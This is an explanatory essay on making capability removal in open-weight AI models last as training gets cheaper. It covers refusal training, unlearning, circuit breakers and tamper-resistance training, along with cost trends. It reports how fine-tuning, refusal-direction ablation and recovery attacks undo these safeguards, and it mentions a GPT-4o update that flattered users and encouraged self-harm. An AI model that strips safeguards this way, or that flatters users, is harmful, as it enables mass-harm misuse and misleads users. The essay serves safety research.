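# Removing dangerous capabilities from AI models as training becomes cheaper

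## What it means to remove a capability, and for the removal to last

Capability removal is any measure meant to leave an AI model unable, rather than unwilling, to do something. Developers attempt it mainly for dangerous capabilities, which would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example by building a biological weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack. They can filter the relevant material out of the training data, train a finished model to lose the knowledge, or try to make the capability hard to train into the model later. But anyone with a copy of the model can train it further, and training keeps getting cheaper. The price of a removal is therefore what someone would have to spend to get the capability back, and its lifetime is how long that price stays unaffordable.

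### How a model comes to have a capability

A language model is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, set how strongly each unit of its network influences the next. A large model has billions or even trillions of weights. During training, a computer runs some text through the network, measures how badly the network predicted it, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Each adjustment is called a step. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a single step may cover many thousands of them. The amount of computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so researchers use steps and tokens as a rough gauge of how much training an attack takes.

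Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a vast and varied collection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A model learns virology at this stage without anyone setting out to teach it, just as it learns cooking or French, because the collection includes text about it and predicting that text well takes some grasp of the subject.

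In the next stage, post-training, developers turn the raw text predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, or by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. This stage can add real skill, particularly at reasoning through long problems. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

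Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen dataset. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, and so is much of the work outsiders do to adapt published models to legal drafting or to languages with few speakers. It changes the same weights by the same method as pretraining, but starts from a far better point. Anyone who fine-tunes a published model, including an attacker, therefore pays only for a small adjustment and gets the model's other capabilities without having to train them.

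### Refusing and not knowing

Refusal training, the most common safeguard, teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, showed the gap with a harmless subject, geography. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a public model with about eight billion weights, to refuse geography questions. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, including "What is the capital of Canada?" The researchers then had a much smaller model propose candidate answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the refusing copies about each candidate as a yes-or-no question and compared the probabilities assigned to "Yes" and "No". When the true answer was on the list, the refusing copies picked it 90.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 96.2 percent for the untouched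 model, so they could clearly still tell right answers from wrong ones. An attacker would have gained little from this method, because the small model's own majority answer did about as well over all 159 facts.

Refusal is also quick to remove. In a companion experiment on invented facts about film directors, Proud and Fram trained six models to refuse, three of them with a method designed to make the refusal harder to remove. Fine-tuning broke the refusal in all six by the first measurement, at eight steps.

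If a capability were really removed, no way of questioning the model would reveal it. That still would not show that the removal will last. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, constructed a case in which the information about a subject is exactly zero by two different measures, yet the model recovers it in one training step. Whether a removal lasts depends on how fast the model can learn afterwards, which has to be tested separately from what it knows at release.

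### Who holds the weights

How much any of this matters depends on where the model runs.

When a company keeps a model behind its own interface, users send requests and receive answers, but the weights stay on the company's computers. The company can log requests, screen them with separate filters, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and change the model quickly. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. This control is imperfect. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that customers can override safety guardrails this way too. But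 the altered model stays on the company's servers, so the company can delete it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI has also released one, gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of it a month. If evaluators had found a fault like GPT-4o's in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but could not have forced them to. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies survive on private machines. Nobody can therefore undo a release, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later. Filters that a developer ships with the weights don't help either, because users can choose not to run them.

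Someone who steals a model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloaded an open model, and in one respect a better one. A company that expects to watch every request has less reason to remove a dangerous capability from the weights, so a stolen model may be protected only by refusal training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but expresses doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Leaks are better documented. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Meta at first gave its Llama weights only to approved applicants, but someone put them on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

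Intruders can gain access to a model without stealing its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that outsiders had reached a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, reportedly by guessing where it was located. A company can lock out intruders who use a model on its machines, but it can't stop them from using a copy of the weights.

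Monitoring, patching and withdrawing a model all require control of the computer it runs on. Once other people run the model on their own computers, the only safeguards left are those in the weights, which they can edit.

### The cheapest route

Proud and Fram give a definition of successful removal that takes this editing into account. Leaving out a detail about numerical precision, it requires that

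max M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ, over all attacks a in A(B) and all question formats f.

Here θ stands for the released weights, and A(B) is the set of modifications that an attacker with budget B can carry out. M_f is the model's score on the unwanted capability when the tester asks in format f, and τ is the highest score the developer will tolerate. The first condition requires the score to stay at or below τ even when the attacker makes the modification in A(B) that raises it most and the tester uses the most revealing format. A second condition limits the damage to everything the model is supposed to keep, because a developer could satisfy the first one by ruining the model.

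The attacker in this definition always starts from the released weights. A real one need not. Someone who wants a model with a given dangerous capability has three broad options:

- undo the safeguard in the protected model, at cost U (the recovery cost);
- adapt some other available model, at cost A;
- train a new model that has the capability, at cost S (the from-scratch cost).

A sensible attacker takes the cheapest option, which costs C = min(U, A, S). The removal holds against an attacker with budget B as long as C is greater than B.

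Now let the cost fall. If it shrinks by a factor g each year, then after t years the cheapest route costs C/gᵗ, and protection ends when this figure reaches B. Solving for the time T gives

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years.

C is the cost of the cheapest route on the day of release, and B is what the attacker can spend. The cost falls by a factor of g each year, so g = 2 means that it halves every year. The formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, because the decline compounds, and it gives the number of yearly falls needed to bring the cost from C down to B. If C is no larger than B, there is no protection.

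Suppose, for illustration, that the cheapest route costs $1 million and the attacker has $10,000, a hundredfold gap. The protection lasts about 6.6 years with g = 2 and about 3.3 years with g = 4. If researchers made every route ten times as expensive, which would be a large advance, they would add only 3.3 years in the slow case and 1.7 in the fast one, whatever the starting gap. Defenders have to multiply the cost again for each further extension, while the gap closes without any effort from the attacker.

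The formula treats C as a single, smoothly falling number, but the routes can get cheaper at different speeds, so the one that is cheapest today may not be the one that ends the protection. Suppose undoing a safeguard costs $100,000 and training from scratch costs $10 million, and that the first cost falls by a factor of 1.5 a year and the second by a factor of 4. Against the same attacker with $10,000, the safeguard alone would last 5.7 years, but training from scratch comes within reach after 5.0. C can also drop suddenly, because A can collapse in a day. As Henderson and colleagues pointed out, malicious actors can turn to an equally capable open model if one exists, and then even the most careful removal gives no protection against them. Removal therefore achieves more for a developer well ahead of other open releases than for one that is not, though that advantage may not last long.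 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

For an open-weight model, B should be the budget of the richest party willing to remove a safeguard and share the result. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. Calculating a separate protection time for each group would ignore the fact that one group can use another's work. Once a professional team strips a safeguard and publishes the result, an ordinary user only needs to download it. Only one party has to pay for the removal, once, and its budget may be far more than the person who eventually misuses the model could ever spend.

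### Why the from-scratch cost is a ceiling

If no amount of fine-tuning could restore a removed capability, U would be infinite, but C would still be no larger than S. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that the worst outcome for an attacker is having to train from scratch. It reports that fine-tuning models protected by its method cost about as much as starting over, or more. But its tests covered classifiers and image generators, which are far cheaper to train than a frontier language model. Even a safeguard that makes fine-tuning as expensive as training from scratch can offer little protection if training from scratch is cheap.

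Researchers who design safeguards mostly accept this and define their goals and assumptions accordingly. Henderson and colleagues aim to raise costs until an adversary "would rather start from scratch". In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure resistance in fine-tuning steps and exclude attackers who can afford to train from scratch. Their results therefore concern U, and a reader who wants to know C has to look up the other two costs separately.

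The original developer's spending is a poor guide to S, because the attacker needs only one capability and can use cheaper training methods, especially distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. The copy can acquire much of the original's general ability without the resistance built into the original's weights, though the attacker still has to find the missing knowledge elsewhere. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of image generators, excludes replacements trained on the model's outputs from its scope, on the ground that no defence in the weights can withstand this method even in principle. Distillation also does not require access to the weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accuse six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from leading closed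 models on a large scale.

The ceiling also sinks. Even the perfect safeguard would last no longer than it takes for S to fall to B.

### Barriers that money does not measure

Henderson and colleagues described what an attacker needs in terms of compute, data and talent, of which only compute has a ready market price. Data can be scarcer, because developers who publish a model's weights usually keep the training data private. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tested how much this hinders attackers for one method of locking a model against fine-tuning. Attackers who had to use substitute text recovered performance less efficiently at every budget tested. It is uncertain whether the same holds for dangerous subjects, since much of biology, for example, is published. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need to obtain training data would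 hinder an attacker.

The skill required also keeps some people out. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to stay concentrated among well-resourced actors, since running and fine-tuning such a model takes substantial hardware and expertise. But this barrier protects only until someone competent shares a modified copy.

C is the price of a model that can help with a weapon, and it doesn't include the laboratory work of making one. That work still requires materials, equipment and people with the skills to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it difficult to assess how much these requirements hold people back. If they hold people back a great deal, an attacker who can afford the model may still fail, and the end of the protection time matters less than it seems to. A cyberattack has no laboratory stage, so a model's capability leads to harm much more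 directly, and the cost of the capability makes up more of the total cost.

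## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

How long a removal lasts depends on how quickly the cost of an attacker's cheapest route to the capability falls. Matching an older model keeps getting cheaper, even though spending on the newest models is rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks AI development, the computation used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

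### Why the two prices move apart

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples of falling training costs. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Those drops average out to a factor of about 3.8 a year for the image classifier and 3.2 a year for GPT-3.

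Their explanation fits in one line:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here, i is the money spent on computation for training, and p is the performance of the resulting model. The function f_h converts money into arithmetic operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as training methods do. As these functions improve, a given p requires a smaller i, so more people can afford that level of performance. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given i also yields a higher p, so everyone gets a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

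As training becomes cheaper, leading developers put all the savings into better performance and then spend more on top, so the newest models cost more to train. Smaller actors can use the same savings to reach capabilities they couldn't afford before. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an unspecified "Capability X", which a large investor reaches first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. By then the large investor is far ahead, with capabilities nobody else can afford.

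That lead matters a great deal commercially but less for dangerous capabilities, because a model good enough to help with a cyberattack is still good enough after better ones appear, unless defences have improved. So the access effect is what makes a removal less effective over time.

The simple version of the model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at once. Pilz and colleagues point out that frontier developers have become reluctant to publish their methods, which instead spread through leaks, departing staff or independent rediscovery. An attacker's costs may therefore fall later than a leading company's. They also expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in expensive general-purpose models, but they allow for exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year.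 A specialised biology model of that size may be cheap to train from scratch on the day it is released.

### Cheaper hardware

The usual estimate is that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, which corresponds to a finding, cited by Pilz and colleagues, that it doubled about every two years. Epoch AI now has a higher estimate, a factor of 1.49 a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.36 to 1.66. It divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. By this measure, performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

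These are purchase prices, paid mostly by very large companies. An attacker is more likely to rent, and rents don't follow the same trend. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reported that the hourly rent of an H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, rose by 22 percent in a month to $3.28 as companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. So a shortage can keep an outsider's hardware costs high for a while, regardless of the long-run trend.

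### Better methods and better data

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with less computation. The most widely quoted estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. Their 90 percent interval runs from a halving every 2 months to one every 22, or from a factor of about 64 a year to 1.5.

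Multiplying the algorithmic figure of 3 by the older hardware figure of 1.4 gives a combined rate of 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI's newer hardware figure raises this to about 4.5. The hardware figures are fairly solid but the algorithmic one is not, so the difference between 4.2 and 4.5 means very little.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since moved well away from its central estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho lists four studies of pretraining with central estimates between 3 and about 20 times a year, and gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 figure, this guess includes post-training. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One common method takes a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with successively less computation, and fits a line through them, but there are often only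 a few such models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a yearly improvement of a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

The statistical approach has a different weakness. It wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 paper estimated.

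*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, gives a still higher estimate. It fits lines through the cheapest models to reach each capability level, and a weighted average of the slopes gives the factor of 60 in the title. The method has the small-sample problem that Ho describes, and the weights are subjective. However, catch-up progress is the relevant measure here, rather than how fast the best models improve, because an attacker who wants an existing capability only has to match an old model.

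Some old models are now cheap enough to retrain as a hobby. GPT-2 was OpenAI's leading language model in 2019. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* analyses a public competition, running since 2024, to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s. At the October 2026 transaction price, eight H100s rent for about $22 an hour, so one person can easily afford an attempt. Another project, nanochat, matches GPT-2's performance at a small fraction of the original cost.

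*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) rejects the broader claims, using nanochat as a check. It argues that much of the measured gain comes from tuning for a particular model size and set of chips, which always reaches a ceiling. It attributes another part to data and distillation, and argues that the rest isn't really an efficiency gain. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares families of published models from 2021 onwards and finds a more than tenfold saving without distillation or synthetic data on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

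### How much of the progress depends on scale

If efficiency had improved by a factor of 10 a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released at the end of 2024. Ho observes that the two models don't look different enough for that. Two recent experiments offer explanations, and both are relevant to whether an attacker with a small budget will benefit from the savings.

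In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models to test whether a new method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. If the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match an old run of C operations, it reduces computation by a factor of f(C). Earlier studies mostly treated this factor as a constant, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C.

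Researchers took a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and reversed its refinements one at a time to measure how much training compute each had saved. Most had reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

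The switch to the transformer was different, because its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. A correction to how developers divide computation between the size of the model and the amount of text gave a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted gave 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 a year, compared with 22,000 in the 2024 study. At a very small scale, around 10¹⁶ operations, they think the whole decade may have brought a factor of only about 20. That is less than the factor of 32 expected from Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density about every two years.

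How much an attacker saves through algorithmic progress depends on the scale of the model they want to match as well as on their budget. That model may be large, so even a poor attacker may save a significant amount.

The measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models with a modern design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. A model released today already has the transformer design and the corrected balance of model size and training text, so an attacker can't make it cheaper to copy by adopting them. Only improvements made after the release will make copying cheaper, and rates measured from an LSTM baseline are a poor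 guide to those improvements.

This seriously challenges the use of a factor of 3 a year as a forecast, although the experiment behind it was small, with at most about 29 million weights in a transformer. Ho notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of computation. Ho also notes that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

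Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the data explanation. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ training operations, the newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Updating both from their 2019 to their 2025 versions reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 in all. This is again well short of the factor of about 44 you would get by multiplying the separate gains.

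Patel and Han give several reasons why 1.57 is so far below 3. For example, some refinements help only in large models or with long texts, and the study leaves out newly collected and synthetic data. On the other hand, they suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of low-quality text. Most of their text collections are also selections from the same web archive, and selections from a fixed stock can't keep improving forever.

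Neither experiment measured anything like a dangerous capability. Text selected to raise scores on general multiple-choice tests may do little for specialist virology, so an attacker retraining a model on virology might benefit less. I would not rely on this, since the attacker could apply the same selection methods to virology papers.

### How long a $10 million model stays expensive

Suppose training a model costs $10 million in computation today. The table shows how long that cost would take to fall to $100,000, and then to $10,000, under different assumptions.

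| Assumption | Yearly factor | Years to $100,000 | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, older figure | 1.4 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| Hardware only, newer figure | 1.49 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Newer hardware figure and 1.57 from Patel and Han | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Newer hardware figure and 2.1 from Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Older hardware figure and 3 for algorithms | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
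| Newer hardware figure and 3 for algorithms | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Newer hardware figure and Ho's guess of 10 | 14.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Once algorithms are included, Epoch AI's revision of the hardware figure shortens the time for a hundredfold fall in cost only from 3.2 years to 3.1. The dispute over how fast algorithms improve matters much more, but even with the low estimate from Patel and Han, the cost falls a hundredfold in under five and a half years. The 13.7 years in the first row would apply only if training methods stopped improving altogether, which none of the studies above gives any reason to expect.

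The calculation covers only computation. Staff, failed trial runs and data collection would add to the cost, and these expenses may not fall at the same rate.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can cut the computation needed for a given capability all at once. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer weights, and training it took 3 percent as much computation. This is a more than thirtyfold reduction, equivalent to about two and a third years of progress at a factor of 4.5 a year.

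The comparison leaves out the cost of training the original model. This is a flaw when judging overall scientific progress, and Ho warns that it can inflate estimates of efficiency. An estimate of an attacker's costs should still exclude it, because someone else has already paid for the original. However, the new model still has to learn any removed subject from another source.

Model outputs that can be used to train other models are getting cheaper too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark level falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token, at equal performance, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. These are prices for using models, and they depend on competition between sellers as well as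 on technology, so they don't belong in the table above.

### Open weights as a free starting point

An attacker who can download a suitable model does not even have to pay for distillation, so the key figure is how long an open-weight model takes to match the best closed ones.

Open models trail the best closed models in general ability by about four months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured this delay for January to May 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI notes that the average gap of 8 points was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the delay at three months. Edwards and Emberson caution that leading companies don't always release their best models, in which case the true gap is wider.

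The measured gap also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public questions can leak into training data or influence what developers optimise for, so the longer figure is probably closer to the real difference in ability.

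Cyber is the one dangerous capability with good recent measurements. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

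The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, matching its cyber capabilities to a closed model from February 2026 and its overall capabilities to one from December 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, by then the newer GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch's own cyber index. Because the methods differ, Epoch's estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again since AISI's test.

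The open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the closed models AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. AISI warns that the delay could change, since no open-weight model it had tested matched the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

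At a rate of 4.5 times a year, the cost of reproducing a model falls by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.4 in four to seven months. Over the same period, if the recent pattern holds, another developer publishes an equivalent model, and an attacker then has to pay only to remove its safeguards, if it has any. For cyber capabilities, other developers' releases are therefore likely to end a removal's usefulness well before cheaper training does.

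It is much less certain whether the same holds for biology. AISI says its results support no inference about other capabilities, and an open-weight model that keeps pace in programming and hacking may contain less knowledge about pathogens, particularly if its developer filtered the training data. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US comparison models, but how much that helps an attacker depends on how good the answers are.

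## Removing capabilities after training

A developer often learns that a model has a dangerous capability only when evaluators test the finished model. Retraining without the relevant text would mean paying for pretraining twice, which makes editing the existing weights attractive. Methods for doing this range from teaching the model to decline requests to trying to prevent it from relearning the subject. Attackers have quickly undone most of them, because the edit either hid the knowledge without erasing it or resisted only the kind of attack its designers had trained it against.

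### Teaching a model to decline

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge almost untouched, so it is very cheap to undo. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Larger models aren't much better protected. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reported that fine-tuning cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to below 1 percent, with no apparent loss of general performance.

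Part of the reason is how models represent refusal. As a model reads text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one fixed pattern in these numbers, a "direction", controlled refusal in each chat model it studied. Adding the pattern made the models refuse harmless requests. After it was removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests complied with many of them, so the knowledge needed to answer was separate from the pattern.

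Later work complicates this picture a little. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Removing any one left several components of refusal intact. But a more complicated refusal mechanism can still be switched off. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested open models designed to resist fine-tuning. Two simple attacks that involve no training raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

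Conversely, fine-tuning broke three models that Proud and Fram had hardened against suppression of the refusal direction in their film-director experiment. Under the suppression attack, the three models still refused 89 to almost 100 percent of the time, while the ordinary refusal models' rate dropped to zero.

Circuit breaking, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), is meant to disrupt the harmful answer itself. It trains a model so that the activations behind harmful output point in a direction unrelated to their original one. A model that starts on a harmful answer should then be unable to continue it, however the user phrased the request. The method has little effect on ordinary conversation, but retraining undoes the protection. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) ran five fine-tuning attacks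 on a circuit-broken version of Llama-3-8B. Harmful requests then succeeded 84.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

### Scrambling the activations

Unlearning is more ambitious, since it is supposed to leave nothing for an attacker to unlock. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the best-known method for removing dangerous knowledge, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), and the test that most of this research relies on. The first version of the test had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote the questions asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive.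 Models scored about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge.

RMU needs two collections of text. The "forget" collection covers the unwanted subject, and the "retain" collection stands for everything else. In the form given by *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), training minimises a loss with two parts:

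L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget text

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain text

Here h(x) is the edited model's activations at one chosen layer when it processes a passage x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activations at the same layer. The vector u is a list of random numbers, scaled to length one, that the developer draws once and keeps fixed. The number c sets how far along u the target lies, and the double bars with the exponent denote squared distance.

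The forget term reaches zero when every passage on the unwanted subject produces the same activations, c·u. These activations carry no information about the passage, so the later layers can't distinguish one virus from another. The retain term reaches zero when ordinary text produces exactly the activations it did before. The weight α balances the two terms. If it is too small, the edit damages the whole model, and if it is too large, the edit removes little of the unwanted knowledge.

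An early version of the method steered activations towards those of a self-described novice instead of a random target. It reduced the score of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on the biology questions from 65.5 percent to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell by only 1.5 points. The damage was concentrated in related subjects, and the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which a developer would want to keep.

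The results also looked robust. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer failed after 2,500 steps, although fewer than 50 had been enough on the original model. But Li, Pan and colleagues designed their method mainly for closed models, whose users see only the output. The loss doesn't require the facts to be removed from the weights. The edited layers can satisfy it by detecting the subject and adding enough noise to obscure the facts, in which case anyone who can remove the noise can recover the knowledge.

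### Knowledge that was still there

Two studies from 2024 showed that models largely kept the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which scored 29.9 percent on the biology questions, compared with 64.4 percent for the original model. After they fine-tuned it on ten examples from outside the removed subject, it scored 61.6 percent. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have survived the edit.

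For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to refuse the same questions. The same treatment brought that copy to 57.0 percent, so on this test RMU was slightly easier to undo than refusal training. RMU did hide the knowledge more thoroughly, since reading answers directly from the intermediate layers gave 31.8 percent with RMU and 48.2 percent with the refusing copy.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) precisely distinguishes hiding information from removing it. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 rather than 1948. If an unlearning method had really removed the date, the weights it produced would not be predictably different. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the date must be zero.

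Deeb and Roger test whether an attacker who has some of the facts that a developer tried to remove can recover the others from the model. The facts are independent, so knowing the year of one event doesn't help in guessing the year of another. They fine-tuned unlearned models on 628 facts and tested them on 157 others. With RMU and two other unlearning methods, the models regained at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training.

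Deeb and Roger also compared facts from pretraining with random birthdays they had taught the model. The birthdays were harder to recover after unlearning. Experiments on invented facts are popular because they are clean and harmless, but they may therefore make a method look more durable than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

Even completely removing a capability would not guarantee that it stays removed. Rosati and colleagues constructed a case in which it could be recovered in one step. They also point out that two networks can compute exactly the same function but recover a capability at different speeds because their weights are arranged differently.

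### Rehearsing the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, brings the attack into the training process. Tamirisa and colleagues begin with a model that has already undergone ordinary unlearning. The computer then simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, measures how well the attacked version handles the forbidden subject, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the next attempt will go worse. It repeats this cycle 750 times. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

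λ₁ · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

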